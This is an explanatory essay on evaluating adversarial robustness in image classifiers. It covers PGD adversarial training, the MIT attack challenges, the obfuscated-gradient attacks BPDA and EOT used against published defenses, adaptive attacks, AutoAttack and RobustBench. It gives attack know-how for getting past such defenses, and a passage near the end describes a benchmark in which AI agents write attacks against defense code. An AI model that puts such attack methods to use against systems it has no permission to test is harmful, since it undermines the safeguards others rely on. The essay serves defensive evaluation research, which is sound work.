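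The network in the middle row classifies more altered images correctly than clean ones, so 95.1% cannot be its robust accuracy. The one-step attack uses the correct label to set the direction of each pixel's change, and it produces such a narrow range of patterns that a network can learn to read the label from the pattern. Someone who trained and tested with this attack alone would have reported a near-perfect defense, even though PGD fools the network on every image.

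### A hundred thousand restarts

PGD, too, could look strong only because nobody has tried a better attack. To find out, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each, until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers.

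The runs reached different peaks. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, in nearly perpendicular directions. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball therefore seems to contain a great many separate peaks of similar height. If so, it hardly matters which one PGD reaches.

This is good evidence about typical peaks but much weaker evidence about the highest one. If a share p of the points in the ball lead to some higher peak, then 100,000 uniform random starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^100,000, which is about 5% for p = 0.003%. The experiment can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only a higher peak that attracts more than 0.003% of starting points around one of these images. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated peaks with much higher loss could exist,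 but argue that gradient methods would struggle to find them.

But an attacker doesn't have to choose starting points uniformly. *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) argues that uniform starts differ in their pixels but produce nearly the same network outputs, especially if the network has been trained to be insensitive to small changes. The paper's method picks a random weight for each class score, takes two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum, and starts PGD from there. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the class scores at these starting points were 6.4 apart on average, compared with 0.38 for uniform starts.

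With 20 restarts for each attack, the better starting points modestly lowered accuracy on the MIT group's CIFAR-10 model, from 46.03% under ordinary PGD to 44.32%. On feature scattering, another group's defense that uses a different kind of adversarial training, the same change cut accuracy from 56.49% to 39.52%. PGD with uniform restarts was close to the best known attack on the MIT model, but not on every other network.

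Measured accuracy can be too high even when the losses are tightly clustered. On MNIST, going from 1 to 20 restarts of 40-step PGD lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, which means 280 more of the 10,000 test images were misclassified. If the typical peak loss for an image is just below the level at which the predicted label flips, a slightly higher peak is enough to flip it.

### The first-order adversary

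Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these experiments that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss (first-order information) will not find inputs with significantly higher loss than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attackers. They considered this class of attacks universal for current practice because nearly all optimization in machine learning uses gradients.

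The MIT researchers compared their limit to gradient-based attackers with cryptography, where a standard security claim covers only attackers limited to polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Similarly, a classifier perhaps need not resist an attacker with unlimited powers of optimization. They defined their limit by gradients instead of computing time because researchers did not yet understand how hard many machine-learning problems are to compute.

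I would not lean on the comparison very far.

The cryptographic limit covers every algorithm that runs fast enough, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas a limit to gradient methods excludes some attacks that need little computation. One is Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, ran it on the MIT group's MNIST model alongside three gradient-based attacks. Square Attack was the strongest of the four, leaving 88.56% of images correctly classified, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient-based attack. On the CIFAR-10 model it was weaker than the best gradient-based attack, leaving 53.10% correctly classified compared with 44.28%.

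Mądry and colleagues had expected models to be more robust against attackers without access to gradients. The MNIST result is a small exception, and gradient attacks with far more restarts later did slightly better than Square Attack.

### What the networks achieved

These are the main results from the 2017 paper:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
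| One-step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, same number of steps as in training (40 and 7) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, more steps (100 and 20) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps with 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss (40 and 30 steps) | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy (100 steps with 20 restarts, and 7 steps) | 95.7% | 64.2% |

An ordinary MNIST network of the same design had 99.2% accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy fell to 6.4% under the one-step attack alone. The robust MNIST network therefore lost almost no clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the robust network lost about 8 percentage points of clean accuracy and still misclassified more than half of the images under attack. Mądry and colleagues called that result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

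Network size mattered a great deal in the MIT experiments. Small MNIST networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though networks of that size could learn the digits under ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

The wide network's average loss on PGD-altered training images was 0.0218, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of roughly 98%. As measured by PGD, the network had come close to solving the saddle-point problem on its training images, but it classified fewer than half of PGD-altered new images correctly. The objective is an average over all images of the kind, and low adversarial loss on the training set was a poor guide to it.

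### An open invitation to attack

Mądry and colleagues also invited other researchers to attack their models. MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017) opened in June, and MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* (2017) followed in July. An entry was a file containing one altered version of each of the 10,000 test images, with no pixel value more than ε from the original. The organizers checked that the entry stayed within this limit, ran the model on it and posted the model's accuracy.

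At first the organizers published the training code and the network design but kept the weights secret. They also published a cryptographic fingerprint of each model file, so anyone could later confirm they had not swapped the model. Entrants had to build their images on other networks and hope the images also fooled the secret models. The best such entry reduced the MNIST model's accuracy to 92.76%. The lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.39%, from an attack the organizers had entered as a baseline.

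The MIT team released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights in December, and opened new leaderboards for white-box attacks. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the later entries, a method that targets the wrong classes one at a time. The table gives the models' accuracy under successive attacks. AutoAttack's scores come from the paper that introduced it, not from the leaderboards.

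| White-box attack | Year | MNIST model | CIFAR-10 model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organizers' best PGD entry | 2017 | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 2018 | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2019 | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| Tashiro and colleagues | 2020 | 88.13% | 43.99% |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| Guided Local Attack | 2021 | 88.00% | no entry found |

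By the time the MNIST challenge closed in May 2022, almost five years of attacks had lowered its white-box score by 1.62 points, or 162 images. The CIFAR-10 score had fallen by about 3 points by 2020. Some attacks took a huge amount of computation, such as the 1,000 restarts of 1,050 steps that Tashiro and colleagues used for each MNIST image. These scores are still upper bounds, but after so many attempts it would be surprising if the true values were far lower.

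Stating a norm and a radius is not enough to make results this durable. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* compared AutoAttack's results with the published claims for 49 models, all at a stated norm and radius, and found that 13 of the claims were more than 10 points too high. In addition to stating a norm and a radius, the MIT group had used a strong attack and given others the means to check its work.

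The contest also showed that keeping weights secret does little to protect a model that anyone can query. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) attacked the released models without using their weights, only by submitting images and observing the output. Accuracy fell to 91.47% on MNIST, with an average of 233 queries per successful attack, and to 47.16% on CIFAR-10, with an average of 569. The CIFAR-10 figure is almost the same as the 47.04% that the organizers' PGD attack reached with full access to the weights.

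### Where 0.3 and 8/255 came from

Neither the 2017 paper nor the challenge rules derive the two radii. Mądry and colleagues write that S should capture perceptual similarity between images, then state ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. They report no test of whether people still recognize the images at those radii.

The MNIST value had precedents in the work of Goodfellow and colleagues, who used 0.25, and Papernot and McDaniel, who used 0.3. The gray-image argument also rules out 0.5 and above. The paper gives neither a reason nor a precedent for the CIFAR-10 value. When Croce and colleagues later trusted inherited radii to preserve the label, they were relying on a judgment that this paper, at least, never states.

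The radii may have been chosen to make the test difficult, though this is only an inference. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on undefended networks needed an average L∞ change of 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10 to reach a randomly chosen wrong class. Both standard radii are about twice those distances, large enough to defeat an ordinary network on nearly every image. This could also explain why the MNIST radius is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 radius, since the attack distances differ by a similar factor. It would be a reasonable way to set a difficult test, but radii chosen this way don't measure what people can see.

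The choice of 0.3 also shaped the MNIST network. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and that each of those computed max(0, αx − β) for a single pixel x. With α = 1 and β = 0.35, for example, a black pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 still produces zero, but one raised to 0.4 produces 0.05. Such thresholds suit MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and they probably explain why the network's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined more smoothly. When the group built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image, so thresholds alone were not enough for robustness.

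"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes the L∞ ball as a natural notion that others had recently studied, citing Goodfellow and colleagues, and leaves "more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity" to future research. The paper's MNIST model did much worse in later tests under other norms.

The provisional settings soon became standard. By 2020, the AutoAttack paper listed nine MNIST models evaluated at L∞ 0.3 and 28 CIFAR-10 models evaluated at 8/255 or its rounded equivalent, 0.031. The online catalog robust-ml covers published white-box defenses and lists each one's threat model, clean accuracy and claim, along with any outside analyses. It even lists defensive distillation as an L0 defense with ε = 112, which was originally the cap on the attack's search.

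## Nine ICLR 2018 defenses tested on their own terms

The MIT paper was one of the defense papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted for its 2018 meeting. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested all nine accepted defenses that were claimed, without proof, to withstand a white-box attacker, so they could not be accused of picking easy targets. They left out two defenses with proofs and one whose designers claimed only that it resisted attackers without access to the model.

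Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked each defense under the threat model in its own paper. They noted that it is often easy to find invisible changes slightly outside that model's limits, but such changes would not have disproved the published claims. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they attacked every test image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they attacked 1,000 random images and aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, because mistaking one class for a similar one, such as a German shepherd for a Doberman, is a minor error. Each attack ran for between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps.

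| Defense | Dataset | Norm and radius | Accuracy under the designers' own attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | no defense claimed | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | L2, 0.005 | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | one-step attack only | 0% |
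| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | L∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2, 0.005 | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The two L2 radii are scaled for image size, apparently in different ways, and the unclear units make them hard to check. For MNIST, Athalye and colleagues equate a scaled distance of 0.0019 with an ordinary length of 1.45, which is roughly 1.45 divided by 784 pixels. By that rule, the Defense-GAN radius of 0.005 is a length of about 4. On ImageNet, the same rule would allow changes big enough to wipe out the picture, so 0.005 must be a root mean square there.

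The two defenses that held up are both forms of adversarial training. The MIT group's model kept 47% accuracy under attack, about what the group had reported. Na and colleagues, who designed cascade adversarial training, had measured 16% accuracy under a strong attack at a radius of 0.015, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. Na and colleagues' claim was accurate but modest, since the MIT model classifies over 70% of images correctly at that radius.

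The other seven relied on broken gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six as fully circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. One of the six, local intrinsic dimensionality, is a measure for telling adversarial examples from ordinary images. Ma and colleagues proposed it for research and not as a defense, though they also reported that an attack designed to evade it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues evaded it with images they made without using any knowledge of the detector. The detector classified 97% of them as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

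Some groups had also combined their defense with adversarial training. With this combination, thermometer encoding reached 80% accuracy in its designers' tests and 30% under the new attack. The MIT model does better than 30% without the encoding.

### Gradients an attacker can't use

Defensive distillation, an earlier defense, can leave a network with useless gradients as a by-product of training. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for a special case of gradient masking, in which the design of the defense itself makes gradients useless. They found three kinds and gave an attack technique for each.

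Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the defense has no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, encodes a pixel brightness of 0.66 as the string 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel gets the same string, so the gradient is zero even though a larger change would alter the string and perhaps the predicted label.

The input transformations of Guo and colleagues shatter gradients too. They clean each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. One of their methods deletes random pixels and fills the gaps so as to make the image smooth, which removes noise and, they hoped, adversarial changes as well. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, the defended model is f(g(x)). An attacker can't differentiate g, but a good cleaner returns nearly the same picture, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1. That suggests using

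$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the original as if the cleaning step weren't there. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

A small example shows why BPDA works. Suppose the linear classifier from earlier, with w = (3, −4) and b = 0, has a cleaner that rounds each coordinate to the nearest 0.1. (Guo and colleagues tested a similar rounding of brightness values.) The point (0.62, 0.38) has label +1 and rounds to (0.6, 0.4), which scores 0.2, so the model classifies it correctly. A tiny change to the input doesn't change the rounded values, so the true gradient is zero and ordinary PGD has no direction to move in. BPDA uses (3, −4) instead, so the attacker lowers the first coordinate and raises the second.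 With steps of 0.04, the first step gives (0.58, 0.42), which still rounds to (0.6, 0.4). The second gives (0.54, 0.46), which rounds to (0.5, 0.5) and scores −0.5. The model is now wrong, and neither coordinate has moved by more than 0.08.

Against the random pixel deletion, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Clean the current image several times, deleting different random pixels each time.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at each cleaned version and average the results.
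3. Move the uncleaned image along that average to raise the chosen class's probability, keeping the total change small.

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Guo and colleagues had failed to break their defense with white-box attacks and attributed much of its strength to the attacker not knowing its random choices. Using BPDA and averaging, Athalye and colleagues made the classifier give every image the wrong label they had chosen for it.

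The attacker must keep the cleaner in place when computing the model's output. Removing it there, as well as in the gradient calculation, made the attack many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend. Thermometer encoding outputs a string of digits, so the identity function isn't a suitable stand-in for it. Athalye and colleagues instead replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp.

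### Random choices and long loops

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they classify an image. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The answer is to average over many draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If t is a random transformation of the image,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

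Stochastic activation pruning switches off random units inside the network, and its designers had tested it only with a one-step attack. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy to zero.

Random resizing and padding, a defense by Xie and colleagues, enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. They tested an attack on a few fixed patterns of size and position and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". An attacker doesn't need to try all 12,528 patterns, because a change that works on a good sample of them usually works on the rest. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% by averaging over random patterns, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

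Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that run a long computation on each image before classifying it. Defense-GAN trains a network G to generate digits from a list of numbers z. It then searches for the z whose digit is closest to the input, and classifies that digit. Differentiating through this search is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, so the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

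Athalye and colleagues respond with a technique they call reparameterization. The attacker sets x = G(z) and searches for a z that gives a misclassified digit close to the original, instead of changing the pixels of x directly. A perfect version of the defense's search would return G(z) unchanged, so the attacker can leave the search out and differentiate through G once. The attack always succeeded against that idealized defense, with changes roughly one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

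Reparameterization failed against the real Defense-GAN because the defense's imperfect search changed the images enough to undo the attack. BPDA succeeded 45% of the time. BPDA also broke PixelDefend, which likewise uses a long computation to clean images. There is therefore less evidence for reparameterization as a way to test real defenses than for the other two techniques.

### Warning signs

Broken gradients leave traces in a paper's own results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

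- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks, which don't use the model's weights, succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change don't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling inside the norm ball finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger radius doesn't make the attack more successful.

Each of these results should be impossible if the attacks are working properly. A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and use a black-box attack, so a white-box attack that does worse must be a poor one. In the thermometer encoding paper, images made to fool another model lowered the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. Defense-GAN's designers had attacked it with no limit on the size of the change and still fooled their strongest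 model less than 5% of the time.

The same problem still occurs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read voting ballots, found that two networks had gradients of exactly zero because their confidence had rounded to 1 or 0, much as in defensive distillation. A different loss function fixed this. On another network, a PGD-style attack did not become steadily more successful as ε grew.

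Researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network, and its designers had reported none of the signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with a radius of 4/255, one version raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the same network without noise.

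### What counts as a break

Carlini and colleagues insist that every defense needs a threat model, applying the familiar scientific requirement that claims be falsifiable. "This model is robust" isn't falsifiable because it doesn't specify which attacks count, so the designers can dismiss any successful attack as unfair. Carlini and colleagues also require a threat model for research with no security purpose, since people who only want to measure worst-case behavior still have to define the cases.

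This is why Athalye and colleagues count an attack as a break only if it stays within the stated norm and radius. But they don't let designers restrict the attacker however they like. They reject limits on computing time, for example, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defense more robust.

Testing each defense under its own threat model sharpened evaluation by making disputes much easier to settle than the one over distillation had been. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 0.031, and the retest found 9% at the same bound, so the two results contradicted each other.

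These defenses specified a norm and a radius, but most of their reported robustness figures were still far too high. Stating the limits made the claims easy to refute but no more likely to be true. A single successful attack can refute a claim, while designers can try only some of the attacks that must fail for it to hold. The convention doesn't specify how thoroughly they must test. It also relies on other researchers to check the claims, and Carlini and colleagues counted about ten papers proposing defenses for each paper re-evaluating them. Checking is also slow. For the ICLR defenses, rebuilding the models took five times as long as attacking them.

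### Thirteen more defenses

An obvious remedy was to expect designers to use adaptive attacks, which are built for the particular defense under test. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defenses whose designers tested them this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Code also became easier to get. Four of the nine ICLR defenses had complete public code, while the designers of all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study published theirs or shared it on request.

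Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses from recent leading conferences and attacked each under a norm-bounded threat model its designers had used. The attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of every defense. All the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues picked the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so their results can't be used to estimate how often published defenses fail. They did, however, report the results for every defense they picked.

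One defense, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is useless, as the defense's designers intended. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step, and accuracy at 8/255 fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The model had also undergone adversarial training, so the defense had destroyed the robustness that such training normally provides.

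Another defense combined several networks through an error-correcting code, so that a few wrong outputs wouldn't change the final label. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at L∞ 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image gray. They took the downward slope of the accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, although the curve should have fallen to the level of guessing. Accuracy stayed high because a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the implementation lost numerical precision. Removing the chain and changing the loss reduced accuracy at L∞ 0.031 from the claimed 57% to below 20%, and targeting each wrong class separately with several restarts reduced it to below 5%.

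A third defense was a detector that added noise to each image and checked whether the class scores shifted unusually. It could recognize images altered by PGD, which tend to produce overconfident predictions, and by Carlini and Wagner's attack, which tend to lie close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the class scores of each altered image match those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to zero, below the rate at which the detector flagged unaltered images.

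A defense against L0 changes had not been tested against an adaptive attack. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker changes 55 pixels. The new attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to beat the thirteen defenses. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out how to adapt it to their own. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

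### Recent re-evaluations

By 2025, researchers had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses. One of the more closely argued recent cases involves Ensemble Everything Everywhere, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. The defense makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of one network, and combines them with CrossMax, a rule that limits any one layer's influence.

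Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original tests could be trusted. They changed the final layer of the model so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It found only 60% of them. The successive improvements to their own attack show where the apparent robustness had come from:

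| Attack at L∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that uses a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

These figures come from only 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 47.9% to about 14%.

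An earlier version of the study accidentally broke the rule on threat models. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack code allowed changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the stated limit. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image. A stated limit lets defenders refute attacks that exceed it. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and now save the altered images to a file for a separate program to check, much as the organizers of the MIT challenge had done with entries since 2017. Fort argued that the defense keeps some robustness when attackers respect the limit, and 11% is more than an undefended network would keep.

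Diffusion-based purification, a newer and stronger form of image cleaning, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why the simplest form of BPDA, which treats the cleaning step as the identity function, does poorly against it. That approximation is fair for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave a clean image almost unchanged, but not for diffusion models, which change even clean images considerably. An attack that fails because of a bad approximation is poor evidence that the defense is robust.

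In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute diffusion-based purification's reputation for robustness to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each altered image only once. Purification is random, so an attacker whose image fails can submit it again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of fooling the model, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is about 88%. Kassis and colleagues found that the defense collapses when tests allow repeated attempts. A complete threat model for a randomized defense therefore includes the number of attempts as well as the norm and radius.

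At least one recent cleaning defense has largely withstood attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that pass an image through a learned compression program. One of them, Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used gradients computed through the defense but failed against black-box attacks and attacks with substitute gradients, a clear case of gradient masking. Another, tuned to produce realistic images, lost little accuracy under the same attacks. The attack that used this second defense's true gradients was usually the strongest or nearly so, as expected if those gradients are informative.

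AI agents can also automate some adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones written as exercises for students. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to below half of clean accuracy. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the published defenses and 87% of the exercises.

In their preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tracked earlier, weaker agents through each stage. The best agent on the published defenses got 31 of the 51 running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and broke 11. Some failures were ordinary programming problems. For example, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. In other cases, the agent had gradients that didn't lead toward adversarial examples, and it never found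 a way to fix them. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures don't measure what current agents can do.

The benchmark uses the same radius for every defense on a given dataset, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whatever radius the designers claimed. A successful attack therefore refutes a published claim only if the designers claimed robustness at that radius or a larger one.

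## RobustBench: ranking models at one radius

By 2020, published defenses were hard to compare because papers often used different norms, radii and attacks, and many of their figures were far too high. The robust-ml catalog had collected the claims, but it relied on volunteers to test them, and Croce and colleagues found that too few did. Their project, RobustBench, fixes a norm and a radius for each dataset, runs the same attacks on every model, and ranks the models by the share of test images they still classify correctly under attack.

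RobustBench had several forerunners. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted contests in 2017 and 2018 to find the most robust models, but each had a deadline and so recorded only the best defenses at the time. DEEPSEC, a 2019 benchmark, averaged its results over many attacks. Averaging overstates a model's robustness, because an attacker can pick whichever attack works. A model that withstands nine attacks on every image but always fails against the tenth would average 90%, even though its robust accuracy is zero.

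A ranking with no deadline needs attacks that work on models nobody has built yet, without an expert to adjust them each time.

### Four attacks with nothing to tune

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein had proposed such a set, called AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow published advice on testing could produce poor evaluations, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without fine-tuning for each defense. PGD, for example, needs a step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

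Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

1. Begin with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball.
2. Stop to check progress at preset points. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come at steps 22, 41, 57 and 70.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving.
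4. After halving, return to the best point found and continue from there.

Auto-PGD takes long steps early to explore the norm ball, then shorter steps to approach a nearby local maximum of the loss. Croce and Hein compared it with PGD at seven fixed step sizes on four adversarially trained models, including the MIT group's two, and Auto-PGD reached a higher loss in every case.

The two Auto-PGD attacks differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to zero when a network's logits are very large, as in defensive distillation. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

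$$\text{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, m is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and s₁ and s₃ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the logits are 6, 4 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss, so overconfidence alone can't deprive the attack of usable gradients. The loss becomes positive once another class outscores the correct one. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes, one at a time.

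The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, much as Carlini and Wagner's attacks do. The fourth is Square Attack, the random search that did well against the MIT group's MNIST model. It uses no gradients and gets 5,000 tries per image.

### Forty-nine models on one scale

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 30 points for eight models, including an MNIST model that fell from 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used an attack that required far more computation, with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also adapted the attacks to randomized defenses by averaging over 20 random draws. Accuracy fell in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

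The results for four CIFAR-10 models show why they combined different attacks. Each figure is the percentage of images still classified correctly.

| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Designers' figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT group's model | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 | 60.6 |
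| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| A model by Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

The three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same result on the MIT group's model, but at least one fails badly on each of the other models. FAB doesn't fool k-Winners-Take-All on any image, and the cross-entropy attack finds almost none of the adversarial examples for the model in the last row.

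The table also reverses a ranking. Feature scattering was almost 14 points more robust than the MIT group's model in the figures their designers reported, but it is 7 points less robust when both models face the same attacks.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy on k-Winners-Take-All fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. In response, they made AutoAttack flag a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. Athalye and colleagues had listed this kind of result as a warning sign, because an attack without access to the weights should not beat one that has them. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defenses.

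### What the leaderboard admits

RobustBench uses radii inherited from earlier work: 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet. A separate set of rankings covers ordinary image corruptions, which involve no attacker.

To enter a model, its designers must have a public paper and share the weights, though not necessarily with everyone. The organizers then run AutoAttack themselves. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard shows the lower score in a separate column, "best known robust accuracy", and ranks the model by that score.

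Three kinds of model can't enter:

- **Models with zero gradients**, such as those that round their inputs. Gradient-based attacks fail on them, and a workaround such as BPDA has to suit the particular defense.
- **Randomized models.** Averaging over random draws is not always enough to attack them, and because the same image can get different labels on different runs, even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
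- **Models that run an optimization loop on each image**, as Defense-GAN does. Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

The excluded features match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. Croce and colleagues argue that defenses with these features often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They also acknowledge that randomization can help and that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard. They prefer a reliable ranking of some defenses to an unreliable ranking of all, and they promise to lift the restrictions if someone finds a standard test that works.

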